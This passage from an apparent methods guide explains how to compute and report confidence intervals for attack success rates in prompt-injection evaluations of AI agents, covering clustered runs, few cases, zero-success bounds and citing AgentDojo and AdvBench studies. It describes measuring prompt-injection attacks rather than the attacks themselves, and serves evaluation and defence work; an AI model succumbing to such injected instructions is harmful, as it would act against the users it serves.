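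Both models can handle unequal numbers of runs, but their intervals depend on the assumed distribution. With α = 0.3 and β = 1.2, we would expect the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time on one or two cases in 40. But if the attack works half the time on 16 cases and never on the other 24, no case has a success rate above 50%. A simple check is to plot the observed success rates beside those the fitted model predicts.

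Nguyen and Fithian ran a similar check on METR's data. If a task's length fully determined a system's chance of success and all runs were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be unanimous (all successes or all failures), but 83% were. Their model therefore includes effects for the task family and the task, and a beta-binomial correlation between repeated runs of one system on one task. The fit then gives less weight to each run when a system has many runs on the same task.

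Priors need the same scrutiny as distributions. Longjohn and colleagues give an example in which model B is truly better than model A, but only on the smallest of three tasks. The bootstrap interval for A minus B runs from −5.9 to 1.0 points and includes zero, while their Bayesian interval runs from −2.1 to −0.3 points and correctly favours B. But their priors were centred on 50% accuracy for A and 52.5% for B, and each carried as much weight as 4,000 questions, while the small task had only 200. The Bayesian analysis reached the right answer largely because the priors already favoured B. A developer whose priors favoured its own model this strongly would have the same advantage, so a report should state the prior and show how much the interval changes without it.

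### When there are few units

The clustered standard error and the cluster bootstrap both give intervals that are too narrow when there are few units. Both measure how far the units lie from their own average, and the units tend to lie closer to that average than to the true rate. With K units of equal size, this makes the estimated variance, on average, (K − 1)/K of what it should be. The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, as it was for a handful of seeds.

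The table shows the combined effect when units have equal numbers of runs and their success rates are roughly normally distributed. The percentile bootstrap has about the same problem.

| Units | Actual coverage of an uncorrected 95% interval | Correct t multiplier | Increase in margin after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 2.78 | 58% |
| 8 | 89% | 2.36 | 29% |
| 10 | 90% | 2.26 | 22% |
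| 20 | 93% | 2.09 | 10% |
| 40 | 94% | 2.02 | 5% |

The usual correction is to multiply the variance by K/(K − 1) and use the t multiplier for K − 1 degrees of freedom. If every unit has the same number of runs, the corrected clustered standard error gives the same interval as the first method, so an evaluator may as well average within each unit from the start. If the sizes differ, she can use the jackknife, which recomputes the ASR with each unit left out in turn and calculates the variance from the changes. This also shows whether one unit dominates the result.

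The wild cluster bootstrap is another common correction. To test whether the true ASR could be 10%, for example, an evaluator subtracts 10% from each case's success rate, flips the sign of each difference at random, and divides the average difference by its standard error. She repeats this thousands of times with new random flips, and rejects 10% if the result without flips is more extreme than at least 95% of the results with them. The confidence interval contains every rate that this test doesn't reject.

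Five units are too few even for this method. They allow only 32 patterns of signs, and each has a mirror image that is just as extreme, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 6.25%. She couldn't reject any rate at the 5% level, so she would have no 95% interval. The method also works best when the differences are roughly symmetric around zero, which they aren't if an attack works on a few cases and never on the rest.

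Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, then simulated 200 evaluations at each rate for each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in all. The ordinary plus-or-minus interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies it in large samples. Even with 100 independent questions, the 95% version contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate too rarely, while Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage even in small samples.

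They then simulated questions in clusters, using a beta-binomial model with an average ICC of about 0.6. In small samples, intervals based on the clustered standard error did not reach the intended coverage. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals also failed because they ignore clusters. Only intervals from a Bayesian beta-binomial model had the intended coverage at every sample size.

That result is weaker evidence for Bayesian methods than it appears, because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same distributions that their Bayesian model used as priors. When the two match, a 95% credible interval must contain the true rate 95% of the time on average, apart from computing error. When they tried data that didn't match the priors, Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the CLT methods. Their simulation shows that a clustered standard error with a multiplier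 of 1.96 isn't enough for a small evaluation. It doesn't show whether the simplest method, a t interval on the cluster averages, also fails, because they didn't test it.

### When no attack succeeds

If the judge had found no successes in the 1,000 transcripts, the t interval would be 0% ± 0% and the clustered standard error would be zero. Every redraw in the cluster bootstrap would contain only failures, so all 10,000 ASRs would be zero. More redraws wouldn't help, because resampling can't produce successes when the data contain none.

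This can happen even if the attack is a real threat. If it always works on 5% of cases and never on the rest, 13% of random samples of 40 cases will include none that it works on. For those samples, the three methods would give an ASR of exactly zero.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *When Consent Outlives Context*, which uses AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. They measured how much the ASR of each of six models rose between two conditions and computed intervals by resampling the attack targets 2,000 times. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the rise was 35.1 points, with an interval of 30.6 to 39.5. Claude Sonnet 5 had no successes in either condition, so every resample gave a difference of zero. Zhang and colleagues call this interval "degenerate" and do not treat it as informative.

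That is better than printing "0.0 to 0.0", but a reader still needs an upper limit. Even if Claude faced all 508 attack cases in the study and they were independent, an ASR of up to 0.6% would be consistent with no successes. The limit is higher if the cases share targets. The bootstrap can also mislead when there are only a few successes. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rise was 0.4 points, with an interval of 0.0 to 1.1. That interval includes zero, but the true rise must be above zero because the baseline ASR was zero by design and the attack sometimes succeeded.

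An exact bound avoids the problem. If n independent units all fail, the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that would produce n failures in a row 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 independent transcripts, the bound is 0.3%. For 40 independent cases whose runs always agree, it is 7.2%. If the 40 cases are eight emails in five versions each, and the versions always agree, it is 31%. The 8.8% given earlier for 0 of 40 is higher than 7.2% because it is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one.

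The engineer can use 0.3% because his cases are fixed, even if the success rate differs from case to case. The buyer should normally use 7.2%, which doesn't require assuming that runs of the same case agree. Each case either had at least one success in its 25 runs or had none, so she has 40 yes/no results, all "no". The 7.2% is an upper bound on the share of such cases that would show a success within 25 runs, and the success rate per transcript can't be higher than that share.

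Reruns therefore do little to rule out rare weaknesses in new cases. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs 299 prompts without a harmful response to rule out a harm rate of 1% with a 5% risk of error, provided the trials are approximately independent. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough if its prompts are independent. With a design effect of 2, they would count as only 260 independent prompts, which is too few. To rule out a harm rate of 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 3,000 independent prompts.

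A clean result can still be strong evidence about common harms. Kaur compares two models, one with half the harm rate of the other. If the higher rate is 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the safer model by a factor of nearly 14. If the higher rate is 0.1%, the same result shifts them by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur also reviews eight test suites and finds that current benchmarks are large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

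Evaluators who stop early need extra caution when successes are rare. Pilditch's software stops rerunning a case or a group of cases once the credible interval is narrow enough. On nine test settings, each with about 200 items and ten planned runs per item, this cut the number of trials by 57% to 97% without changing the overall conclusions. But intervals also become narrow when nearly every run fails, so the software could stop just before the first success. To reduce this risk, it treats the interval as five times wider than it is when the estimated success rate is below 1%. Pilditch examined this safeguard separately because the lowest success rate in the nine settings was about 5%.

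### Effective sample size in an exact interval

The bounds of 0.3% and 7.2% are far apart, and an evaluator might want a bound in between. With an ICC of 0.4, the 1,000 transcripts have an effective sample size of 94. Putting n = 94 into the formula gives an upper bound of 3.1%. She could also use the effective sample size when there are successes. For a 20% success rate, she would enter about 19 successes out of 94 into a Clopper-Pearson interval.

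The objection is that a Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees its coverage only for a count of successes in a fixed number of independent trials. The 94 here is an effective sample size calculated from an estimated ICC, not the number of trials actually run. If the ICC estimate is poor, the interval will be too narrow or too wide, so calling it "exact" would be misleading.

Survey statisticians nevertheless use a version of this approach that Edward Korn and Barry Graubard proposed in 1998 for rare outcomes in clustered surveys. Their method reduces the effective sample size further to allow for the limited number of clusters, from 94 to about 89 in the running example. The resulting interval is about 12% to 30%, compared with 11.7% to 28.3% for the t interval. It extends further above the 20% estimate than below it, which suits a low success rate, and unlike a plus-or-minus interval, it can't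 fall below zero.

When no attempts succeed, the effective sample size gives a sensible bound if the evaluator knows the ICC. Suppose 7.2% of cases are vulnerable to an attack, which works 42% of the time on those cases and never on the others. The ICC is then 0.4 and the overall success rate is 3.0%. A sample of 40 cases would contain no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time, so the correct upper bound for this pattern is 3.0%, almost the same as the 3.1% from the effective sample size. Other patterns with the same ICC give lower bounds, such as about 1.5% under a beta-binomial model.

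But she can't estimate the ICC from 1,000 failures. The data fit an attack that works 42% of the time on rare weak cases just as well as one that works every time on them. In the second situation, the bound is 7.2%. A Bayesian model doesn't remove this problem, because the prior has to supply the missing information about the ICC.

| Assumption about the 1,000 failures | 95% upper bound for new cases |
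|---|---|
| All transcripts are independent | 0.3% |
| Beta-binomial model with a known ICC of 0.4 | 1.5% |
| Effective sample size of 94, from a known ICC of 0.4 | 3.1% |
| Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian model and priors | about 4% |
| No assumption about how runs of a case agree | 7.2% |

She could borrow an ICC from a similar evaluation that had some successes, such as the same cases run on a weaker agent. Since the ICC depends on the system, she should report the result alongside the 7.2% and say where the ICC came from.

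The same caution applies if all the successes come from one case. Suppose the attack works in all 25 runs of one case and in none of the runs of the other 39, for an ASR of 2.5%. The t interval runs from −2.6% to 7.6%, and the cluster bootstrap gives about 0% to 7.5%. Because each case's runs either all succeed or all fail, the evaluator can count one success in 40 cases and use the exact interval, 0.06% to 13.2%. The effective sample size is also 40, because the ICC estimated from these results is 1, but that estimate rests on a single vulnerable case.

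### What to report

A reader can't check an interval without knowing what the evaluator counted. Miller recommends printing the number of clusters next to the number of questions, with the standard error in brackets below the score. An attack evaluation needs to report somewhat more because it usually has several levels. The table shows a report with enough detail for the buyer's question.

| Item | Running example |
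|---|---|
| Target population | New prompt-injection cases of this kind, if these 40 can stand for a random draw |
| Fixed in the claim | This agent and its settings, this judge, one attempt per transcript |
| Independent unit | The case; no two cases share a template or source text |
| Counts at every level | 40 cases, 25 runs per case, 1,000 transcripts |
| Successes per transcript | 200 of 1,000 |
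| Successes per case | 16 of 40 broken at least once in 25 runs |
| ICC | 0.4, estimated from these results |
| Method | Average per case, then a t interval with 39 degrees of freedom |
| Result | 20% per transcript (95% interval 11.7% to 28.3%) |

The row on what the claim holds fixed is easy to forget. Kaur points out that even for the same model, the harm rate can change with how the evaluator tries to elicit harm, the scoring rule, the threat model or the sampling method.

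The table also gives a denominator at the same level for each success count, whereas Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator in the nine documents mentioned earlier.

The evaluator should choose the unit and the method before she sees the results. Otherwise she could compute intervals by transcript, case and template and publish the narrowest. If she isn't sure which unit is right, for example because some cases might share a source, she can report the interval for each unit and state the assumptions behind the narrower one.

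She should also publish the number of successes and runs for each case and label its template or source. This takes 40 lines for 40 cases. The engineer can use those lines to compute his own interval for the fixed set, 18.1% to 21.9%. If someone later discovers that the 40 cases came from eight emails, they can group the lines by email and recompute the interval without rerunning the agent.
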